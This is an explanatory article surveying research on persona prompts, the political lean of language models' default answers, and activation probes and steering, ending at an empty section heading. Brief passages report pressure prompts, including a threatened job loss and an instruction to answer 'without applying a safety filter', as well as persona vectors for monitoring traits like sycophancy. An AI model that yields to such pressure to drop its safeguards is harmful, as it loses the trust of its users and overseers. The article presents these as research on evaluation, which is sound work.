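# Assigned viewpoints in language models: how persona prompts change answers to opinion questions

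## What does it mean for a language model to take a viewpoint?

A language model is a computer program that calculates what text is likely to follow a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them opinion questions. An opinion question, such as whether a country should tighten its gun laws, is one on which informed people disagree and no answer key exists. A user can also tell the model who to answer as. This instruction, called a persona prompt, may name a political party, list a person's age, income and religion, or supply a whole life story. It often changes the model's answers. Survey researchers use persona prompts to try out questionnaires before they pay human respondents. Chatbot developers are interested in them because one product has to serve people who disagree.

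Whether such a shift amounts to taking a viewpoint depends partly on where a model's answers come from and how researchers read them.

### From a prompt to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) formally describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given n tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling procedure draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because of this sampling, two runs on the same prompt can give different answers.

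For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the model's answer probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), using 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They gave the model each question with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter as the next token. Suppose the letters A to D receive 0.36, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09, "E. Refused" receives 0.05, and the remaining 0.05 goes to tokens that match no option. The method drops the last two and rescales the rest to sum to one, giving 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. This is the model's response distribution, which can be compared with the shares of people who chose each option. In 2023, rescaling could hide how much probability fell outside the listed letters, because some models put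 only about 30% on them. With the open models in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), over 99% falls on the options.

There are other ways to obtain a distribution, and they give different results. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared letter probabilities with the distributions a model produces when told to write out a string of 30 sampled answers or to state the percentages directly. They scored each method by its total variation distance from human answers, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. GPT-4 scored 0.550 on letter probabilities, 0.278 on the string and 0.229 on stated percentages. Spreading answers evenly over the options scores 0.363, so GPT-4 does much worse than an even spread on letter probabilities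 and clearly better on the other two methods.

Asking a chat model the same question many times yields little of the variety expected from polling a crowd. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) put the same question to GPT-4o under the same persona 50 times. For 57% of persona-question pairs, all 50 answers were identical. When they pooled one answer from each of 100 personas, the result was 0.46 away from Pew's figures, while a single request for the percentages, with no personas, came within 0.22. Raising the temperature, the setting that flattens the probabilities before sampling, doesn't help much either. On some of their test prompts, the favoured answer was so dominant that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature near 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

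### Many authors, then one assistant

The lack of variety comes from how developers build these systems. They first train a model only to predict the next token in a vast body of text by many authors. To continue a politician's speech well, the model has to predict what that politician would say, and to continue a quarrel on a web forum, it has to predict both sides. A model at this stage is called a base model. In post-training, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust it so that helpful, accurate responses become more probable. A chatbot's default answer, the one it gives when nobody assigns it a persona, is a product of both stages.

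Jang and colleagues studied the effect of post-training in OLMo-2, a model family released with versions from every stage of training. They asked each version to sample from simple artificial distributions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and measured how far the results were from the target. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example responses, 0.411 after training on preferences between responses, and 0.442 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Further training as such does not seem to be the cause, because in another family, Qwen2.5, a version trained further on code sampled about as well as its base model, while the version trained to follow instructions did far worse.

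Survey questions show a partly similar pattern. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares three base models with the assistants built from them on 59 Pew questions about the economy. In one test, the models answered as individual survey participants, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, the models predicted the percentages directly. For the largest pair, the base model's simulated participants came closer to the human distribution (0.274, against 0.427 for the assistant; lower is better), but the assistant predicted the percentages better (0.185, against 0.223 for the base model). Post-training appears to make a model better at describing a public but worse at imitating its members. Whether this holds for the largest commercial systems is unknown, because their developers do not release the base models.

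A persona prompt adds tokens to the model's input without changing the weights learned in training. The model then calculates the probability of each answer given the whole input, including those tokens. In 2021, Pew asked Americans whether they supported or opposed limiting the number of Chinese students in the United States, with four options from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". The invented prompts below present that question in three ways.

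| Persona | Text placed before the question |
|---|---|
| None | (nothing) |
| Label | Answer as a Republican would. |
| Full profile | You are a 58-year-old woman from Ohio. You finished high school, rent your home, go to a Protestant church every week and vote Republican. In an earlier survey you said that trade with China costs American jobs. |

Researchers word persona prompts in different ways. Santurkar and colleagues supplied a label as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, in an autobiographical sentence, or in an instruction to pretend. Meister and colleagues asked for an answer from "a group of Democrats" rather than from one person. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) uses a persona made up of gender, age band, region and education. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses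 a more detailed prompt, giving the model a real Baltimore resident's profile and answers from a 2025 survey before asking the new questions.

Republicans disagree among themselves about Chinese students, so a model given the label "Republican" should produce a spread of answers. If it always picks "strongly support", it misrepresents the group, even if that is the group's most common answer. A model given a profile of a real person should produce one answer, which a researcher can check by asking that person. A model that answers a survey under either kind of prompt is called a synthetic respondent.

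### An individual with opinions, or a player of roles

There are two common ways to think about what a persona prompt acts on. One treats the model as an individual that has its own opinions, which a questionnaire can bring out, and that impersonates someone else when given a persona prompt. Researchers who give a model a personality test and report the score as its personality take this view, often without saying so. The steadiness of chat models gives it some support, as does the strength of their default answers. For example, Santurkar and colleagues found that an early OpenAI model assigned more than 99% probability to approval of Joe Biden.

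Shanahan and colleagues proposed the other account, in which the model plays roles and there is no underlying performer with views of its own. They illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot playing the game usually hasn't chosen an object, even if it replies that it has. It generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits equally well. On their account, a role works the same way. The prompt "answer as a Republican" could describe many different Republicans, and each further sentence of the conversation narrows the set. A model asked ten survey questions in ten separate conversations may therefore be playing ten different Republicans, since nothing carries over between conversations.

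Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, also reject the individual view, because even an unrelated chat about chess or grammar shifts the values a model expresses. They prefer the term "perspectives", since models also learn from log files and from code written by thousands of people, and neither has a character behind it. In their view, no prompt is neutral, and even one without a persona sets a perspective, if only through the language it is written in.

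But Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and most people use assistants. For assistants, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a position between the two accounts. It proposes that the model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Studies of activations, the numbers a model computes internally, support this by finding that the Assistant shares representations with other characters. On this view, we can talk about the Assistant's opinions roughly as we talk about Hamlet's. The model's default answers then also come from a role, though one that training has made unusually strong.

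It is unclear how strongly the Assistant's own preferences influence what a model writes as someone else. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide their next request. Heads means a harmless probability exercise, and tails means a request for help with mass poisoning. Asked to continue the user's sentence, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while the corresponding base model stayed near even odds over many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote as the user, and the same could happen when it writes as a persona. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest something similar. They propose that an assistant told to be a Republican may be the Assistant playing a Republican, which would make its answers less varied because they all come through a single character. They concede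 that their results also fit another explanation, in which post-training narrows all output and characters play no part.

The role-play account seems the better starting point for base models, and the amended version seems better for assistants. Neither account shows whether a model plays its role accurately.

### Four things the phrase can claim

Someone who says that a model "takes a Republican's viewpoint" may mean only that its answers change when it is given a Republican persona. Researchers can test this by running the model once with the persona and once without it, and they don't need survey answers from actual Republicans.

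The statement may instead mean that the answers match those of the people described. This is called fidelity, and testing it requires data from those people. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that researchers easily confuse fidelity with responsiveness, because a demographic label can trigger an exaggerated association that changes the answers a lot without making them match the group's. As one check, they recommend including questions on which groups hardly differ. A faithful persona should barely change the answers to those questions.

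A persona's answers are coherent if they fit together across questions and when the wording changes. A model can match a poll without giving coherent answers. Suppose 60% of Republicans favour limits on Chinese students and 60% favour a tariff, and that these are mostly the same people. A synthetic sample can reproduce both figures while pairing the answers at random, in which case its respondents do not resemble the party's voters even though both totals are correct. The main test in *Latent-Predisposition Personas* is therefore how the correlations between its personas' answers compare with those among human respondents.

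The most demanding claim is that the model's answers rest on the viewpoint's reasons. A model could pick the right option for a Republican because its training text contained poll results, even if the concerns a Republican might raise about espionage or university places played no part. Wu and Bodhwani point out that agreement in answers is not evidence of agreement in reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tests whether models follow the decision policies of particular organisations. It found an example in one domain, where models made decisions with similar accuracy but differed widely in how closely they followed the values behind those decisions.

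One of these claims can be true without the others, so evidence for one should not be read as evidence for another. A caricature, for example, is coherent but matches no real person. A model that reasoned strictly from conservative principles might reach conclusions that few conservative voters share, because voters do not reason strictly from principles.

### Three aims for a system that serves people who disagree

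The claim that matters depends on what the system is for. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims for pluralistic alignment, which tries to build systems that serve people with conflicting values. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate these aims with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

Under Overton pluralism, a model's answer sets out the range of viewpoints people hold or find defensible. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Here the answer would cover expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions, and keeping current access for cars. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Somebody still has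 to decide which views qualify, and including too many produces false balance.

Under steerable pluralism, the model should follow a stated viewpoint faithfully. If it is told to prioritize people with limited mobility, it should work out what that priority implies for the streets and stick to it. This is the aim that persona prompts serve most directly, and it involves fidelity, coherence and reasons. Developers have to decide which viewpoints to allow, and broad labels make stereotyped answers more likely.

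Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as people in a stated population do. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, repeated runs should give those answers in those proportions. This works for a simulated poll but much less well for advice, because a resident who asks once would get one of the three positions at random, and the model would give a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. It also requires choosing a population, and it is far from obvious which one a chatbot with users worldwide should reflect.

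### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Researchers mostly use two measures to compare a model's answers with people's. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, where P(y) and Q(y) are the shares of answers that choose option y in each distribution. It equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far those answers would have to move along an ordered scale. The three positions on car-free streets form such a scale, so we can use them in an example with two imaginary models.

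| | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep current access | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | |
| Model X | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Model Y | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The differences are 0.3, 0 and 0.3 for Model X and 0.3, 0.3 and 0 for Model Y, so half their sum is 0.3 for both models. Both have 0.3 too little on broad expansion. Model X has the missing 0.3 at the far end of the scale, two steps away, so its Wasserstein distance is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Model Y has it on the neighbouring option, so its distance is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

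Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance because, when everyone answers "a great deal", it counts "a fair amount" as less wrong than "not at all", while total variation treats the two alike. They divide the distance by its largest possible value, which is one less than the number of options, so here their figures would be 0.3 and 0.15. This method assumes that all steps on the scale are equally long. Total variation is safer for options with no natural order.

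The choice of distance measure can change a finding. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared their base models with an even spread over the options in 21 combinations of model and group. The models beat the even spread in 20 combinations by Wasserstein distance but in only 11 by total variation, because many of their errors landed next to the right option.

Both measures can also miss errors. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other favour an option, and a model swaps the two percentages. Overall support is 50% in both the real and the model's answers, so the distance for the whole population is zero, even though the model is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

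They also make it possible to measure whether a persona brings the model's answers closer to the group's or only changes them. The measure is the distance from the group to the default answers minus the distance from the group to the persona's answers, so a positive result means that the persona brought the model closer. Suppose the residents in the table are all under 35, Model Y shows the default answers, and a prompt to answer as a resident under 35 moves them to 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The answers have moved by a total variation of 0.7, and toward broad expansion, which the young residents do favour more than the default suggests. But their distance from the group has grown from 0.3 to 0.4, giving a result of −0.1. The default answers were the better match because the persona moved the model too far.

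## How far does a persona move a model's answers from its default?

We need to know a model's default answers to measure how far a persona moves them. These defaults are closer to some people's opinions than to others', which affects how large a persona's effect appears.

### Whose opinions default answers resemble

Santurkar and colleagues used their Pew questions, in a dataset called OpinionQA, to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans. Their score is one minus the rescaled Wasserstein distance, averaged over the questions, so a perfect match scores 1. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the models was. Base models came closest to people with moderate politics and low incomes, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback came closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. The base model davinci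 scored 0.772 for very conservative Americans and 0.774 for liberals. The later text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.721, a drop about twice as large for the very conservative as for liberals. On religion, though, text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, made the same kind of comparison between countries. They gave a chat model from the AI company Anthropic the 2,556 questions in their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, which come from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. The model's default answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, though on some questions they were far from all of them. For example, when choosing between a good democracy and a strong economy,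 the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

Those models are now obsolete. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 more recent ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and the 60,000 voters in a large election survey. The researchers gave the models the same bills, court cases and survey questions, and placed models and people on common scales. Among voters, every model was on the Democratic side. Several were more liberal than the average strong Democrat, and even the most conservative were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. Among members of Congress, the models looked more moderate, spread out between the two parties. The prompts asked each model to pretend to be a voter, a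 judge or a legislator, so these are not strictly default answers. But when the researchers removed this instruction from the voter questions, most answers stayed the same.

Aldahoul and colleagues explain the moderate results by noting that an average can hide strong, opposed positions. Mistral Large, for instance, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. In the survey data, though, such cancelling out seems to be only a small part of the explanation. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The models also answered the survey about as consistently as strong partisans do. Their votes on bills and court cases were more scattered, and Aldahoul and colleagues note that the text of these rarely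 makes clear which side is the conservative one. Some of the apparent moderation may therefore be noise.

Post-training seems to produce most of the leftward lean. Aldahoul and colleagues compared base models with the assistants built from them in three model families. The base models mostly answered near the political centre, while the assistants answered much like strong Democrats. Qwen 2.5 7B shifted 3.4 points on a scale where strong Democrats and strong Republicans are about 7 points apart. Llama 3.1 70B shifted only 1 point, because its base model already leaned left.

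### What a forced choice leaves out

Most of these measurements make the model pick an answer from a list, which users rarely ask it to do. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested how much this affects the answers. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents pick one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the test places them on a left-right economic axis and a libertarian-authoritarian social axis.

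When the prompt listed the options but did not require the model to pick one, three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. In a sample of invalid answers from all ten models, 63% argued both sides and 6% were refusals. Röttger and colleagues then tried increasingly forceful instructions, up to a claim that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose, but GPT-4 still almost never picked an option.

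Röttger and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for free text that took a clear stance, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 reversed its majority position on 19 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 23. Every reversal went from agreement to disagreement, so at least one of the two formats must bias the models toward a particular answer regardless of the proposition. On economic questions, about two thirds of the changes went from a left-wing to a right-wing position. They conclude that researchers should limit claims about a model's opinions to the setting they tested.

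Later results support that advice. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and also had models vote on real referendums. The models showed the usual left lean on the questionnaire, but on the referendums they agreed most with centrist parties. Two of them voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, both progressive and conservative, which looks more like aversion to change than ideology. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found that answer format shifted results in the opposite direction from Röttger's finding. In a small comparison, Qwen 3 models scored 1.91 points further left on the economic axis (−10 to +10) when they reasoned in text before answering than when they chose an option directly.

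By default, models most often take no side in ordinary conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues put the questions from 1,019 political conversations between people and ChatGPT to five newer models and had three other models judge the responses. Depending on the model, the judges rated 64–80% of responses neutral. The rest were more often liberal than conservative. For Mistral Large 3, 30% of responses were liberal and 6% conservative, while for Grok 4.1 Fast the shares were 20% and 13%. The judges often disagreed, so these figures are rough. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found GPT's text mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 of 107 issues from Sweden's 2026 election.

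Most measurements place models' default answers to the left of the American centre, but how far left depends on the test used. A forced answer also doesn't show that the model would have taken a side if the prompt had allowed it not to.

### Which prompts move a model

Comparing two personas on the same questions should remove some of these problems, because any bias in the format affects both. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons in *Political Plasticity*, using 200 yes/no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom. They gave each model a left-wing and a right-wing prompt and compared how often it answered yes.

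In the first experiment, the system prompt, which holds the instructions a developer gives before a conversation, named the ideology. Most models, including GPT-4.1, hardly changed their answers. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and the small Gemma 2 2B clearly changed their answers on both kinds of question, and Mistral 7B did so mainly on personal freedom. Adding stated positions on nine topics, such as gun control and immigration, made little difference.

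Worked examples had more effect. Bianchi and colleagues put four political questions in the user's message, already answered from the left or the right, and then asked the test question. Answers shifted substantially, mostly on economic freedom, and shifted further as the number of examples rose from one to nine. This method differs slightly from a persona prompt because the model has to infer a viewpoint from the answers instead of being told who to be.

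Bianchi and colleagues then reversed the test questions so that yes meant less freedom instead of more. A model that had taken on a political position should have swapped its yes and no answers. The Gemma 2 and GPT-5 models behaved as expected, but most of the others moved further than before and in the wrong direction. The researchers suggest that these models may be less inhibited when yes is the conservative answer, or may have been trained on similar questionnaires. A simpler possibility is that the examples changed how readily the models said yes to any question, in which case part of the earlier movement was not political.

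The paper's final experiment therefore mixed original and reversed questions, added larger models, and ran in six languages. Answers from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano moved on both axes in all six languages. Answers from most other models moved little, and mainly on personal freedom. Llama 3.3 70B's answers hardly moved in English.

Bianchi and colleagues chart these shifts but don't state their sizes, while studies based on the Political Compass Test do. Debevc and colleagues gave the test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, averaging the scores over 300 versions of the prompt and 14 languages. By default, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis. It scored −7.42 with a Marxist persona and +6.94 with a laissez-faire persona, a gap of more than 14 points on a 20-point scale. Changing the language often shifted scores by only 0.5 to 0.8 points.

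The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, stayed near the centre under every persona. Only half of its answers pointed toward the assigned position, as random answers would, so its place near the centre is not evidence of a centrist leaning. Prompts also had little effect in an earlier study of small models, *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025). In that study, further training on ideological material changed the models' positions considerably, and naming the ideology in the prompt added only minor refinements.

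### Further to the right than to the left

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested whether models move equally far in each political direction. Seven open models took the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 briefly described invented characters, such as a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy. Even without a political label, characters connected with business answered further to the right than average, and those connected with history answered further to the left. But most characters stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the test's map.

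The researchers then added "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to each description. The table shows the average shift in points, where positive numbers mean a move to the right or toward authority.

| Model | Right-authoritarian: economic | Right-authoritarian: social | Left-libertarian: economic | Left-libertarian: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
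| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction. It moved the three largest by about 5 points economically and 7 socially, while the left-libertarian label moved them by at most 2.4 points. The left-libertarian label also pushed three of the small models to the right economically, perhaps because "libertarian" usually goes with free markets in American politics.

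Llama 3.3 70B's answers moved 5 to 7 points here, whereas they hardly changed when it was given nine worked examples in experiments by Bianchi and colleagues. Although the two studies use different questions and scoring, the contrast suggests that a model may follow a position stated in the prompt but not one it has to infer from examples.

Much of the asymmetry may come from the starting point. Most characters already answered as left-libertarians, so that label required a smaller change. With Gemma 3 12B, the laissez-faire persona moved the answers 9.67 points and the Marxist persona moved them only 4.69, yet both sets of answers ended up at a similar distance from the centre. The model therefore seems twice as easy to move to the right as to the left only when the shift is measured from its default.

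The asymmetry almost disappears when models are asked to argue a side. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, at least half of the responses took the requested side on 97% or more of the propositions, whether the models were asked to argue for or against. Naming a politician can also shift a model's answers. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) describes a study by Batzner and colleagues in which six commercial models answered as German parliamentary leaders and shifted toward those leaders' parties.

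A centrist persona mostly changes how strongly a model answers. In tests by Debevc and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on about 60% of items by default, and on about a quarter when told to be a centrist. But the share of its economic answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%, and the share of its social answers that leaned libertarian did not fall.

### A persona that models do not carry out

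Debevc and colleagues found that one political persona, the authoritarian left, repeatedly failed. Excluding the smallest model, 74% of economic answers pointed left as requested, but only 48% of social answers pointed toward authority, slightly below chance. A search found refusal phrases in only 0.04% of the explanations on social items. Instead of refusing, the models stayed in role and chose the libertarian option. For example, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement of racial superiority by appealing to class solidarity, and rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation.

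Safety training could explain this, but not by blocking authoritarian answers in general, since the same model gave them on 81% of social items when it answered as a member of the authoritarian right. The questionnaire may also be part of the reason. It counts agreement with a statement of racial superiority as authoritarian, but a committed Stalinist could reject that statement and be just as authoritarian. On such an item, the answer counted as a failure may be more faithful to the persona.

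In another test, Debevc and colleagues told models with no persona to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". Agreement with the racial-superiority statement rose by 1.32 steps on the four-option scale, but agreement with a statement about astrology rose by 1.20. The instruction may have made the models readier to agree with anything, so the result is weak evidence that safety training suppresses some answers. The cause of the authoritarian-left failure remains unknown.

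### When a persona overshoots

National personas also move answers. Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from each of six countries would respond, and overall its answers became most similar to those of people in that country. Translating the questions did not have this effect. When the questions were in Russian, the model's answers still resembled those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans more than those of Russians.

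A persona can improve the match with a group's answers overall but worsen it on some questions. One survey question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, the model answered "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time. When asked how a Russian would respond, it gave that answer 73.9% of the time and explained that Russians tend to hold traditional views on sexuality. In the survey, about 31% of Russians chose it. The persona moved the answer in the right direction but too far, which widened the gap from about 30 percentage points to 43. Someone who compared the persona answers only with the model's default answers would have concluded that the persona worked very well.

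## What changes inside a model when it is told to take a side?

A Republican persona might affect only the last step, where the model picks an option, or it might change how the model represents guns, taxes and the parties earlier on. The model's answers alone can't show which happens. Researchers can investigate this in open models, whose developers publish the weights, because anyone can record and alter such a model's activations while it runs.

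This work has led to two accounts. In one, a viewpoint is a direction in the model's activation space, and the model takes a side when its activations shift along that direction. In the other, a persona changes how the model's concepts relate to one another.

### Directions, probes and steering

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the token as a list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that several of these studies use, has 32 layers, each of which represents a token with 4,096 numbers. We can treat each list as a point in space, with one coordinate per number.

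Suppose a model has only two activations. They average (11, 2) when it reads texts by conservatives and (5, 10) when it reads texts by liberals. Subtracting the liberal average from the conservative average gives (6, −8), an arrow from the liberal average to the conservative one. Dividing this arrow by its length, √(6² + 8²) = 10, gives the model's conservative direction, (0.6, −0.8).

To score a new text, we multiply each of its two activations by the matching number and add the results. The conservative average scores 0.6 × 11 − 0.8 × 2 = 5, and the liberal average scores 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 10 = −5. A text with activations (9, 4) scores 2.2, which puts it on the conservative side. Researchers call a formula like this a linear probe. They often fit its weights to labelled examples by regression instead of subtracting averages, then test the probe on examples they held back.

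Steering means changing the activations along a direction while the model runs. If we subtract five times the conservative direction from (9, 4), the activations become (6, 8) and the score drops to −2.8. The model then calculates the rest of its output from the altered numbers. If its text becomes more liberal, we know that moving the activations along the direction can affect the output.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. To calculate it for two arrows of length 1, we multiply their matching coordinates and add the results. Suppose the conservative direction is (0.6, −0.8) and the direction from "bad" to "good" is (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so steering toward "conservative" does not move the activations toward "good". If the good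 direction were (1, 0) instead, the similarity would be 0.6, and steering toward "conservative" would also move the activations toward "good".

### A viewpoint as a direction

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a political direction in three small chat models, including Llama 2 7B. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They recorded the activations of the model's attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each head, they fitted a probe to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score from these activations. Political scientists calculate this score from voting records, and it runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

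The best probes accounted for about 80% of the variation in the scores of politicians not used to fit them. Probes that could also fit a curve did no better. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was only about 0.15.

A model could pass this test by memorising each politician's published voting score. Kim and colleagues therefore had the models write as 400 American news outlets and applied the probes they had fitted to politicians. The predictions still correlated with analysts' ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80, which is hard to explain by memorised voting scores.

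They then asked the models for statements on nine issues, without assigning a persona, while steering them along the probes' directions. After checking that GPT-4o's ratings closely matched those of ten people, they had it rate the slant of the statements on a seven-point scale. The correlation between the steering and the slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and less well on free speech and trust in science. Steering beyond the range they tested made the text incoherent.

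In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B with differences between averages, as in the example above. They took the directions from English political texts and applied them to a quarter of the model's attention heads. The model's results on the Political Compass Test shifted toward the chosen side under all 11 prompt wordings. The same directions shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests that the model's political representation is partly shared between languages. But in Turkish, steering toward the liberal side raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8, so part of the shift in Turkish may reflect which questions still received an answer.

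### More than one political direction

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, political scientist Wendy Tam (2026) fitted a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Probes at the earliest layers did little better than chance, but by layer 14 they separated the parties easily. At layer 18, the probe scored a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time.

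Tam steered the model along this direction as it completed 150 prompts. When steered left, it completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage. When steered right, it called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers and invented a quotation from a Republican congressman. Sometimes, though, steering changes the sources and tone that go with a side without changing the position. For example, the model opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was steered left or right, but it cited different sources.

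Other results suggest that a single direction captures only part of the model's partisanship. Subtracting the average activations for Democratic tweets from those for Republican ones gave a direction that ranked pairs of tweets correctly only about 72% of the time. When Tam removed the fitted direction from the activations, only some completions became neutral. The model still completed "Medicare for All would" with a warning about patient care and doctors' autonomy. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several dimensions, or that later layers may rebuild what the intervention removed.

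Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, argue that a single left-right direction mixes up separate disagreements. They fitted separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They class economic equality as left-wing and civil authority as right-wing, yet in layer 8 of a Llama 3 model the directions for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.85. By layer 28, the similarity had dropped to −0.17. Probes for the separate questions also generalized better than a single left-right probe to statements from new sources.

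It takes at least two directions to represent the authoritarian left, the persona that models repeatedly failed to carry out. A single left-right line puts economic equality and strong state authority at opposite ends, so it has no place for somebody who favours both.

### Directions for characters

Researchers have also found directions for traits unrelated to politics. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) covers character traits in chat models, including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and reports that their directions can be used to monitor and control changes in the assistant's character. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as the difference in means between two groups of activations.

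In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models, the largest with 70 billion weights, answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a lawyer, a bard or a ghost. They then averaged each model's activations for each character. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 dimensions captured 70% of the variation among the characters. In all three models, the main dimension ran from roles close to the default Assistant, such as consultant and reviewer, to fantastical ones.

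When Lu and colleagues steered a model slightly away from the Assistant end of the axis, it became more likely to take on a role fully instead of describing itself as an AI that could help with legal questions. Steering it further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. The axis measures distance from the Assistant, not which political side a persona takes. But researchers could use it to help test the suggestion that a model with a Republican persona is really the Assistant playing a Republican. Lu and colleagues computed separate averages for responses in which the model kept its AI identity and responses in which it dropped that identity, and researchers could do the same for political personas.

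### When relations among concepts change

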